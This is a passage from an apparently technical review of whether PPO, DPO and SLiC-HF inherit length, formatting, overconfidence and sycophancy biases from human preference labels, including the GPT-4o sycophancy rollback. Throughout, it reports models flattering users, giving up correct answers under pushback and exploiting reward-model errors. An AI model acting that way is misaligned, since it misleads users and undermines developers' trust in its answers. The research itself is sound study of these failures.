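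When the ranking model chose among 64 candidates per post instead of eight, the average summary grew from 38.0 to 40.5 words, but the share that the same model ranked above the references rose only from 86.2 to 86.4 per cent. A larger policy, with 11 billion parameters, reached 96.1 per cent with an average of 36.9 words.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, ran PPO and DPO on the same three datasets, starting from seven-billion-parameter models. WebGPT contains answers to general questions, and hired people chose between them. Stack contains technical answers from the Stack Exchange websites, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD contains dialogue with pairs of responses written by a language model, which was told to make one response in each pair unhelpful. The table gives average lengths in tokens.

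| Dataset | SFT | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 164 |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 248 |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 68 |

PPO and DPO both lengthened answers on every dataset, but PPO lengthened them more. On WebGPT, PPO added 130 tokens, about twice as many as DPO. The gap looks smaller on Stack, partly because a 256-token limit left little room for growth. Singhal and colleagues did not compare the policies at equal distances from their starting points, so PPO may have added more length simply because it changed the model more.

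Answers can lengthen much more under DPO than in these runs. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue data and on the Reddit summaries. Its answers were on average about twice as long as those in the training pairs. A smaller β produced longer answers, as the theory predicts. On the dialogue data with β = 0.1, answers grew to almost twice the length of the SFT model's within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate peaked at about the same time, while length and KL divergence kept rising.

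### How a slight preference becomes a large change

The labels in these datasets favour length only slightly. In Park and colleagues' data, preferred dialogue answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, while preferred summaries averaged 37.9 and rejected ones 35.2. A rule that always picks the longer answer would match 55.7 per cent of the labels in WebGPT, 59.6 per cent in Stack and 63.1 per cent in RLCD.

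Length influenced the scores of reward models trained on these labels much more than it influenced the labels themselves. Singhal and colleagues generated eight answers to each prompt and measured the correlation between length and reward, which was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. They then tracked the gap between the two answers' scores in each training pair over several passes through the data. Most gaps stayed near zero, which suggests that the reward models learned little from most pairs. Large gaps usually favoured the longer answer, even when the labeller had chosen the shorter one. The models seem to have relied on length because it was the easiest pattern to learn.

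Optimisation magnifies the preference further. If the 55.7 per cent figure for WebGPT reflected only a preference for length, the longer of two equally good answers would score 0.23 points higher under the Bradley-Terry model. Singhal and colleagues gave the KL penalty a weight of 0.04, and at that weight the optimal policy would raise the longer answer's probability relative to the shorter one's by a factor of about 300. PPO stops well short of the optimal policy and real answers differ in quality, but the calculation shows why nearly balanced labels can produce a strong trend towards longer answers.

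DPO has no separate reward model, but its implicit reward shows a similar pattern. Park and colleagues found little or no correlation between implicit reward and length on the training pairs. On the policy's own answers, length explained between 30 and 46 per cent of the variation in implicit reward. They conclude that DPO, like RLHF, exploits errors in its reward on unfamiliar text. However, part of this correlation comes from how implicit reward is defined. It is a sum with one term per token, and those terms are positive on average for text the policy writes. Longer answers would therefore tend to have higher implicit rewards even if the labels were neutral about length.

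The loss function can also make answers longer. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to answer length. It proposes a modified loss that reduces this sensitivity, and reports that answers became 10 to 40 per cent shorter while performance improved. If the proof is right, DPO could lengthen answers even when the training labels don't favour longer ones, so not all the growth under DPO is inherited from the labels.

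SLiC-HF may have a stronger version of the same problem, because its hinge loss compares raw probabilities, and longer texts are usually less probable. Suppose every token has a log-probability of −1.5. A 40-token summary has a log-probability of −60, and a 30-token summary has −45. If the labeller chose the shorter summary, the margin of 1 is already met and the label has no effect. If the labeller chose the longer one, the loss is 16 and training pushes the policy towards it. Even if labellers chose longer and shorter summaries equally often, the policy would learn mainly from the pairs where they chose the longer one.

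This could explain why summaries kept growing under the direct variant, though nobody appears to have tested it. Zhao and colleagues instead suggest that the summaries grew because the human comparisons involve other models' summaries, which differ from what the policy would write. Both explanations fit the stable length reached by sample-and-rank, which trains on the SFT model's own summaries.

### Whether the labels cause the growth

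The fairest way to test whether a method inherits bias from human feedback is to change only the labels. Singhal and colleagues came close to this by discarding pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one. They then trained a new reward model and ran PPO again.

On Stack, answers from the policy trained on balanced data averaged 148 tokens, compared with 257 for standard PPO and 203 for the SFT model. Simulated judges preferred its answers to those of standard PPO 57 per cent of the time. On RLCD, balancing reduced the average length only from 94 to 82 tokens, and the reward model's scores still correlated with length at 0.62. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model predicted human choices only 52.6 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, and Singhal and colleagues report no PPO result from it. Balancing also leaves fewer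 pairs to train on, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The Stack result is still good evidence that PPO inherited much of its length from the labels, while the RLCD result suggests that a reward model can learn to favour length even when longer answers win no more often than shorter ones.

Whether PPO lengthens answers depends on which answers the labels favour. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness labels, its scores correlated with answer length at about −0.3, and PPO with that reward model did not make answers longer. A short refusal is often the most harmless answer, so harmlessness labels do not favour longer ones.

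### A length penalty for DPO

Developers using RLHF can subtract a penalty from the reward for each token. DPO has no explicit reward to subtract from, so Park and colleagues derived an equivalent change to its loss. They replaced the reward $r(x,y)$ in the RLHF objective with $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and α sets the size of the penalty. Solving for the best policy and substituting it into the Bradley-Terry model, as in the derivation of DPO, gives the loss

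$$-\log \sigma\Big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)$$

where $\hat r$ is again the implicit reward. When the winner is longer, the extra term explains part of the labeller's choice, so the policy has to change less to account for the rest. When the winner is shorter, the policy has to change more.

Suppose labellers choose an answer 60 per cent of the time and it is 50 tokens longer than its rival. The target gap between the implicit rewards under standard DPO is 0.405. With α = 0.01, the extra term is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, so the target becomes −0.095 and the policy moves slightly towards the shorter answer. With α = 0.008, the extra term is 0.4, which almost cancels the labellers' preference for the longer answer.

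The penalty kept answers much closer to the SFT model's length, although they still grew a little. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summarisation, but neither change was statistically significant. Park and colleagues also compared two groups of models that wrote answers of equal length. A large β kept answers short in one group, and the penalty with a smaller β did so in the other. The models with the penalty had win rates close to 20 per cent higher on dialogue and 15 per cent higher on summarisation. A large β limits every kind of change to the policy, whereas the penalty limits length and lets the policy change more in other ways.

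The measured harm was therefore small, and GPT-4's bias towards long answers may have exaggerated it. But the penalty applies equally to every token, so in the egg example it would count against the useful tip about cold water as well as the pleasantries about breakfast. The developer also has to choose α, and the method works only for a trait that someone has already identified and can measure. Park and colleagues tested only one size of model.

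These experiments from 2023 and 2024 used models that are now several generations old. More recent work covers DPO repeated over several rounds, where the current model writes new answers in each round and a judge labels them. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, asked GPT-4o to infer which features, such as conciseness, format or tone, had decided the preferences. With each round, the mix of features drifted further from that of the model first trained on the original preference data. They attribute this to the model writing answers with a favoured feature and the judge rewarding them, so that the bias accumulates.

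Kim and colleagues' remedy assigns features to each new prompt in the proportions found in the original data and describes those features in the model's instructions. It also reduced the growth in length, although they had not designed it to do so. A model trained in rounds can therefore become more biased than its original labels without any new human labels.

### The objection that longer answers are better

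A longer answer may be better because it explains more, in which case labellers who choose it are not biased and a policy that writes more has learned something useful. One of Singhal and colleagues' experiments partly supports this view. They replaced the learned reward with a formula that depends only on length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward depends only on length and is highest when the answer has exactly $L$ tokens, a target set separately for each dataset. PPO with this reward beat the SFT model in 56 per cent of comparisons on WebGPT, 59 per cent on Stack and 64 per cent on RLCD, as judged by language models. PPO with a reward model trained on thousands of preferences did about as well, at 58, 58 and 63 per cent.

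Even if the judges liked longer answers, that doesn't explain all the results. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56 per cent of comparisons against the SFT model. The longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48 per cent. Training for length must therefore have changed what the answers contained. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, which the SFT model would rarely write, so the policy adds description instead. When they removed the penalty, answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53 per cent.

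They also measured how much of the increase in reward under PPO came from anything other than length, by grouping SFT and PPO answers into 20-token length ranges and comparing them within each range. On WebGPT, only 2 per cent of the gain remained, compared with 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack. The WebGPT figure is unreliable because the SFT and PPO answers overlapped so little in length. A version with a stronger KL penalty, which overlapped more, gave 15 per cent. These percentages describe the learned reward, so they do not show how much the answers improved for a reader.

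Matching answers by length can also mislead, because the matched answers may be to different kinds of question. An SFT model that usually writes 100 tokens may write 200 only when the question is hard, while a PPO model may write 200 for almost any question. A better design gives both models the same prompts and the same length limit.

Testing whether the added length is useful requires different controls from testing whether it comes from biased labels. To test usefulness, a researcher could keep an answer's content fixed and vary the padding, or keep the length fixed and compare the content. Judges should check particular facts or whether a reader can complete a task, because an overall rating may reward length. To test the effect of the labels, the researcher must keep the starting model, prompts, candidate answers, number of pairs, loss function and β constant, and change only how often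 the longer answer wins among answers of equal quality. None of the experiments on length meets all these conditions, though the one using the balanced Stack data comes closest.

### Lists, bold type and a small dose of biased data

Formatting is easier to isolate than length, because a researcher can remove bold type or bullet points without changing the words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) first analysed about 50,000 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. Lists appeared in 38.8 per cent of preferred answers and 31.7 per cent of rejected ones, and bold type in 7.6 per cent and 4.5 per cent. The preferred answers were also longer, at 192 words against 160. Better models may use more formatting, so these figures don't prove that people like formatting for its own sake.

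Zhang and colleagues built pairs of answers that were identical except for one feature. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the version with bold type 89.5 per cent of the time and the version with a list 75.8 per cent of the time, counting each tie as half a win. They did not run this test with people, so the result is stronger evidence of formatting bias in GPT-4 Turbo than in human labellers.

In the most informative experiment, Zhang and colleagues planted a known bias in a version of UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labelled by GPT-4. They removed every pair that contained bold type or lists, then added a few pairs in which the formatted version of an answer beat its plain version. They then measured how often a reward model trained on the data favoured formatting.

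| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7 per cent is no more than about 500. So few pairs could have such a large effect because the two answers in each planted pair differed only in formatting, so the reward model could fit the label only by rewarding the format, and the researchers had removed any pair that might have offset this. In ordinary data, where formatted answers sometimes lose, 500 biased pairs would probably matter less.

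The planted bias then spread to the models' answers. Under best-of-N selection with a reward model biased towards bold type and lists, the share of answers with bold type rose from 42.8 to 51.9 per cent as N grew to 256, and the share with lists from 57.1 to 64.4 per cent. The model that generated the candidate answers already used both features heavily, and selection can only choose among its answers.

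Zhang and colleagues also used DPO to train the same model on its own answers, with different reward models choosing the pairs. The policy trained with the reward model biased towards bold type used more bold than the one trained with the unmodified reward model. The starting model, prompts and loss were the same, so the difference came from the labels, which directly supports the weak reading of inheritance. But training with the unmodified reward model also increased both features, so removing formatted pairs from the data had not made that reward model neutral.

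To compare training methods, they started from an SFT model that rarely used bold type and trained it with the reward model biased towards both features. In offline DPO, the SFT model wrote all the answers before training began, while in iterative DPO and PPO, the policy wrote new answers during training. The last column gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Answers with bold type | Answers with lists | Win rate |
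|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |

All three methods picked up the planted bias, and the ones that trained on fresh answers produced far more bold type. They also gained more in overall quality, which suggests that they had optimised the reward further in every respect. The settings also differed, as the KL penalty weight was 0.1 for DPO but started at 0.01 for PPO, and iterative DPO reset its reference model every round. Zhang and colleagues did not test SLiC, so the case that SLiC inherits formatting bias rests on its loss function and its similar behaviour with length.

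### Stated confidence after PPO and DPO

Confident tone is harder to measure than formatting because it depends on word choice throughout an answer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied a related trait that is easy to count, the confidence score a model gives when asked for one. They had models answer multiple-choice common-sense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. They compared an SFT model with its PPO-trained version, and a fine-tuned model with its DPO-trained version. The models gave a wide range of scores before preference training and mostly high scores after it, under both PPO and DPO.

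Higher confidence is justified if accuracy rises with it. Leng and colleagues checked this for PPO on six sets of questions by measuring expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. PPO generally improved accuracy but also increased this error.

They traced the problem to the reward models. They took answers from a standard test of reward models and added a random confidence score to each, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). Between two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently favoured the one with the high score, even if the test marked that answer as worse. The implicit reward of a DPO-trained model had the same bias.

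To correct this overconfidence, Leng and colleagues trained a reward model further to reward high confidence scores on good answers and penalise them on bad ones. PPO with this reward model produced better-calibrated policies than with the original one on the same prompts. On school mathematics problems, one model's calibration error was 6.4 points lower than under standard PPO, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. The original reward model therefore caused at least part of the overconfidence. A similar change to DPO also reduced calibration error.

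It is less clear that the bias came from human labels. As Leng and colleagues point out, preference datasets rarely contain stated confidence scores, so labellers had few chances to reward them. The reward models may have generalised from a preference for assertive language, which Hosking and colleagues found in human ratings, or they may have given higher scores to answers containing high numbers in any context. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could train one reward model on ordinary pairs and another on pairs balanced for assertiveness, then test both on the same answers with confidence scores added.

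## Agreement with the user: how much comes from the labels

Sycophancy is the bias people most often blame on human feedback. It is harder to study than length or formatting because agreeing with the user is often correct. If the developer wants accurate answers, a label that favours agreement is biased only when the user is wrong or their claim needs qualification. Evidence that annotators like agreement is therefore not enough to show whether their labels teach sycophancy.

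### What Anthropic's helpfulness labels favour

The best-known evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by researchers at Anthropic. They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and all five were sycophantic. An assistant's accuracy fell by as much as 27 per cent when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98 per cent of the time. This doesn't show that human feedback caused the sycophancy, because almost every assistant at the time, including these five, had learned from it.

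The researchers then looked at the labels. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. For each feature $i$, the score $\phi_i$ is 1 if the first answer has more of it, −1 if the second does and 0 if they are level. A logistic regression then predicted the annotator's choice:

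$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\, \phi_i\Big)$$

The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly the choices depend on feature $i$ when the other features are equal. The regression correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of held-out choices. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, was right on about 72 per cent, so the 23 features seem to cover much of what a model can learn from these labels.

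Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of preference. It stayed near the top when the researchers left out part of the data or removed other features, although assertiveness sometimes ranked higher. The effects were small, since no feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. The labels also favoured truthful answers, which conflicted with the preference for agreement when a user was mistaken.

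The regression has two weaknesses as evidence of bias. The figure for belief matching combines two overlapping features, agreement with beliefs the user stated and with beliefs the user implied, which may have helped it outrank features counted only once. More seriously, GPT-4 did not have to judge whether the user's beliefs were true, so agreement with a correct user counted the same as agreement with a mistaken one. Including truthfulness as a separate feature helps, but a regression that only adds up effects cannot show whether annotators still favour agreement when the user is wrong.

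To test this directly, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions for a second experiment and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. Crowdworkers then chose between an answer that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed convincingly. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, meaning those to which Claude 2 assigned a higher probability of being true.

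This was a hard test. The crowdworkers could not look anything up, and the researchers had used a preference model to pick each agreeing answer from 4,096 candidates. But the crowdworkers were judging someone else's misconception, which made the test easier. If Shapira and colleagues are right that people favour agreement more when they label answers to their own prompts, real users would have done worse.

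### When the user is right and when the user is wrong

Researchers at Meta have since separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in a much larger body of labels. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, define sycophancy as endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction, qualification or resistance. They had a language model judge the validity of each claim a user made, then place each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92 per cent of 299 test items.

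The researchers graded 41,783 interactions from three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, users vote on answers to their own prompts. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries choose among four answers, and the researchers split these choices into pairs.

In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5 per cent of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9 per cent, a margin of 10.6 percentage points. The table gives this margin for each dataset, both overall and for particular kinds of claim.

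| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement in HH-RLHF concerns true claims, where a developer would usually want the model to agree. When a user makes an invalid moral claim, such as a poor excuse for treating a friend badly, the margin in favour of the more agreeable answer falls to 3.4 points in HH-RLHF but rises to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena. In Community Alignment, annotators slightly prefer the less agreeable answer to such claims. The stakes of the claim also have no consistent effect. From low to high stakes, the margin rises from 7.8 to 16.3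 points in Chatbot Arena and falls from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

The argument's first premise is that labels depart systematically from what developers want. These results count against the broad version, in which annotators everywhere prefer flattery and label accordingly. The premise still holds for some combinations of dataset and claim, most clearly for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena. Training on labels from Community Alignment would, if anything, make a model slightly less likely to endorse such claims. A developer therefore can't assume, without checking the dataset, that its human labels favour sycophancy.

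Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the differences come partly from how each project collects its labels. A visitor to Chatbot Arena picks a personal favourite, while an annotator for Community Alignment may think more explicitly about values. Chatbot Arena also usually compares answers from two different models, so if the better model tends to be more agreeable, some of the margin may reflect quality. The direction of the overall result was the same with two other graders. The researchers audited the labels but did not train a model on them, so the margins don't measure how sycophantic a trained model would become.

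### Whether a slight tilt matters after training

Margins of this size can still matter once optimisation magnifies them. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59 per cent of comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 per cent in Community Alignment. Suppose a reward model turned these rates into a fixed bonus for agreement, other things being equal. The best policy at β = 0.1 would then raise the share of answers that agree with the user from 20 per cent to about 90 per cent with the HH-RLHF labels, and to about 40 per cent with the Community Alignment labels.

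Those figures include agreement with users who are right. How much of the increase would be sycophancy depends on whether the reward model can distinguish true claims from false ones. Suppose nine in ten claims are true, and labellers choose the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 40 per cent when it is false. Agreement then wins 58 per cent of comparisons overall, and a reward model that can't distinguish the two cases will reward it in both, even though the labellers usually rejected agreement with false claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the same possibility, that a reward model may learn a general association between agreement and reward from a dataset with many valid claims.

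Anthropic researchers found that the preference model for Claude 2 usually scored a correction with an explanation above an agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45 per cent of the time. It also scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence of sycophancy because the bare correction gave no reasons, and a preference for explanation would have the same effect.

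The researchers then optimised answers against this preference model and measured three kinds of sycophancy: biased feedback (kinder comments on an argument the user likes), shifted answers (which move towards the user's stated belief) and repeated mistakes (analysis of a poem that repeats the user's error about who wrote it). Best-of-N selection from up to 32 answers increased biased feedback but reduced the other two. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, biased feedback and repeated mistakes became more common. In a separate run with a different preference model, biased feedback and shifted answers increased, and repeated mistakes showed no clear trend.

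Optimisation therefore did not increase sycophancy in every case. But a fall relative to the starting model does not rule out inheritance, because a less biased preference model might have reduced sycophancy further. To test this, the researchers added a short exchange to the start of the preference model's prompt, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Best-of-N selection consistently chose less sycophantic answers with this exchange than without it. This is close to the comparison needed to test the weak reading of "inherit", although the researchers changed the preference model's prompt and not its training labels.

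They also tried selection on a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, a judge that always preferred the truth still chose a sycophantic answer about 25 per cent of the time, because none of the 4,096 candidates was truthful. The Claude 2 preference model chose one about 75 per cent of the time. For roughly half of these misconceptions, then, a truthful answer was available but the preference model scored a sycophantic one higher.

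### Sycophancy from pairs that look neutral

DPO can increase sycophancy even when the preferred answers are no more agreeable than the rejected ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, by researchers at Stanford and Columbia, measured the share of conversations in which a model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after a simulated user objected, for example by asking whether it was sure or by claiming that an expert disagreed. The test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions and 11 objections.

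Olmo 3 7B gave way to the user in 12.5 per cent of conversations after supervised fine-tuning and 31.6 per cent after DPO. The final stage, reinforcement learning, had little effect on this rate. To find the cause, the researchers retrained the model only on pairs in which Qwen3 32B had written the preferred answer and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. The rate rose to 38.1 per cent according to the paper's appendix, or 35 per cent according to its main text. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent. The prompts, answers and loss were the same in both runs, so the labels caused the difference.

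However, the accuracy of the model with swapped labels fell to 39 per cent on the full set of questions, compared with 58 per cent for the other model. This was partly because many of the swapped-label model's responses contained no recognisable answer.

The researchers searched the training data for examples that could have taught the behaviour. Only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none rewarded giving way. Claude Sonnet 5, used as a judge, classified 5.9 per cent of preferred answers and 6.4 per cent of rejected ones as endorsing a view held by the user. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false view, it was preferred only 10.6 per cent of the time. A developer who audited these labels for sycophancy would have concluded that they discouraged it.

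The mathematics of the labels suggests an explanation. Suppose model C writes every preferred answer and model R every rejected one, with probabilities $p_C$ and $p_R$. Given two answers and no record of who wrote which, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the first is the preferred one:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2) + p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)} = \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \ln\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

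This is the Bradley-Terry model with the reward $\ln(p_C/p_R)$, so the reward that best explains the labels is high for any text that C is more likely to write than R is. In the researchers' test, Qwen3 32B gave way to the user's objections about 22 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. A policy that learns to resemble the first model and not the second may also learn to give way more often, even if no conversation in the data contains an objection.

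The researchers tested the idea by training 15 models on pairs from different combinations of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the writers' sycophancy rates explained 76 per cent of the variation in the trained models' rates. The table shows five of the combinations, with each writer's rate in brackets. Before training, every model had a rate of 12.5 per cent.

| Preferred answers from | Rejected answers from | Rate after DPO |
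|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

In the OLMo 2 rows, the smaller model is the more sycophantic one. Preferring its answers still made the trained model more sycophantic, so the effect doesn't come only from preferring the larger model. The last row doesn't fit this pattern, because Qwen3 4B gave way slightly more often than Qwen3 14B, yet preferring its answers nearly halved how often the trained model gave way. Other differences between the models that wrote the answers must also matter.

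The signal for sycophancy was spread thinly over the dataset. Training on 10,000 of the pairs raised the rate only to 14.3 per cent, while training on 100,000 raised it to 33.0 per cent. A method that had worked well for another unwanted behaviour identified the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible, but removing them did not reduce sycophancy. Zhang and colleagues planted a formatting bias with about 500 pairs, but those pairs differed only in format, whereas the pairs here differ in every way that the two writers do.

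A model can therefore learn a trait from a dataset in which every pair looks unbiased, so checking for visible examples of the trait isn't enough. DPO does not always have this effect. The official version of Tülu 3, whose pairs came from a pool of models and a GPT judge, gave way to the user 11.4 per cent of the time before DPO and 7.0 per cent after. When the researchers replaced the answers in those pairs with ones from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0 per cent.

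Six losses related to DPO, including IPO, KTO and SimPO, also transferred sycophancy, at rates equal to or above DPO's. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone increased sycophancy less than half as much. The researchers did not test PPO or SLiC.

The size of the effect also depends on how the user objects. In the 11 objections, the user says that the answer is wrong without naming another. When the user insisted on a specific wrong answer, the model already gave way 97.5 per cent of the time before DPO, so preference training had almost no room to make this form of sycophancy worse. The rate after DPO was 96.7 per cent.

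### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version, fully rolled out by 25 April, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions to limit it. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

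OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published during the rollback, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explains that the update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. It believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It also believed that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

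This is the best-documented case in which the developer of a major product attributes its sycophancy partly to human feedback. The users who pressed the buttons were rating answers to their own prompts, which is when Shapira and colleagues expect labels to favour agreement most. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not publish a comparison with the same update without the new signal. The case is also weak evidence about DPO, because it concerns reinforcement learning with several reward signals.

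OpenAI's tests before the release also failed to catch the problem. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model anyway. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward signal, so it was poorly suited to revealing a bias in that feedback. OpenAI concluded that it was responsible for interpreting what users' approval meant. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

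### Model size and other sources of sycophancy

Some critics doubt that human feedback is the main cause of sycophancy, because sycophancy also grows with model size. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions after a user had described their views. Larger models chose answers matching the user's views more often, with or without RLHF, and among the largest models further RLHF produced no clear trend. On this account, a large model agrees because it has learned from ordinary text that a passage expressing one outlook tends to be followed by more text with the same outlook.

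The pattern does not hold for every developer's models. A post on the Alignment Forum, *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*, applied one of these tests to OpenAI models that had only been pre-trained. The original davinci model agreed with the user 53.7 per cent of the time and its successor davinci-002 53.5 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean the user's view made no difference. Changing the end of the prompt moved these figures to 56.7 and 52.6 per cent. Two OpenAI models that had learned from human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, agreed more than 90 per cent of the time on questions about language research. Anthropic's models without RLHF may also have had some earlier training as polite assistants, which would make them a poor guide to the effects of pre-training alone.

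Results for newer models are mixed too. In the Stanford and Columbia tests, Llama 3 models gave way more often as their size increased, and Qwen3 models did so less steadily, but the larger OLMo 2 model gave way less often than the smaller one. All of these models had been through post-training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of feedback. The retrained Olmo models are better evidence because they all had seven billion parameters and the same starting point. Their rates ranged from below 1 per cent to 38 per cent depending on the preference pairs.

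Size and pre-training may still explain much of a model's sycophancy before preference training begins. The Anthropic researchers found that their model was already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning, and Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models already had most of their final sycophancy. Neither finding conflicts with the weak reading, which concerns how much sycophancy the labels add or remove. The amplification theorems of Shapira and colleagues even require some agreement in the starting model for optimisation to act on. The objection does show that a model's total sycophancy doesn't measure the bias in its labels.

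Some sycophancy also depends on the text a model is given before it answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 finished models prompts from particular fictional users, designed to invite agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the prompt raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics reduced inappropriate agreement by 1.5 points. When that conversation came between the profile and the prompt, inappropriate agreement rose by only 2.4 points.

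The profile changed the models' behaviour without further training, so biased labels cannot fully explain the increase. They may explain part of it, because preference training could have made the models more likely to adapt their answers to information about a user. Testing the same profiles on one model before and after preference training would help to show how large that part is.

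## How much the choice of algorithm changes the bias

When PPO and DPO train the same starting model on the same pairs, they usually move it in the same direction, but sometimes by very different amounts. This is evidence against the strong version of the claim, that a bias in the labels reaches the model to the same extent under PPO, DPO and SLiC-HF. The experiments on length and formatting are also evidence against it, but weaker, because most of them changed other settings along with the method.

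### PPO and DPO on the same dialogue data

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned four models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on the preferred answers from about 100,000 of Anthropic's dialogue pairs, then trained one copy of each with PPO and another with DPO. PPO's reward model was trained on the same pairs. The table compares the finished models with the originals on five measures, averaged over the four models.

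| Measure | Change from the original model | Stage with most effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with stereotypes | Up 150% | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Wrong actions the model failed to recognise as wrong | From 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) and 40.3% (DPO) | Both stages helped |
| Accuracy on questions that invite common misconceptions | Down 25% | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Leaks of private information | Up 12% | PPO and DPO |
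| Toxic language | Negligible | Small rise, then small fall |

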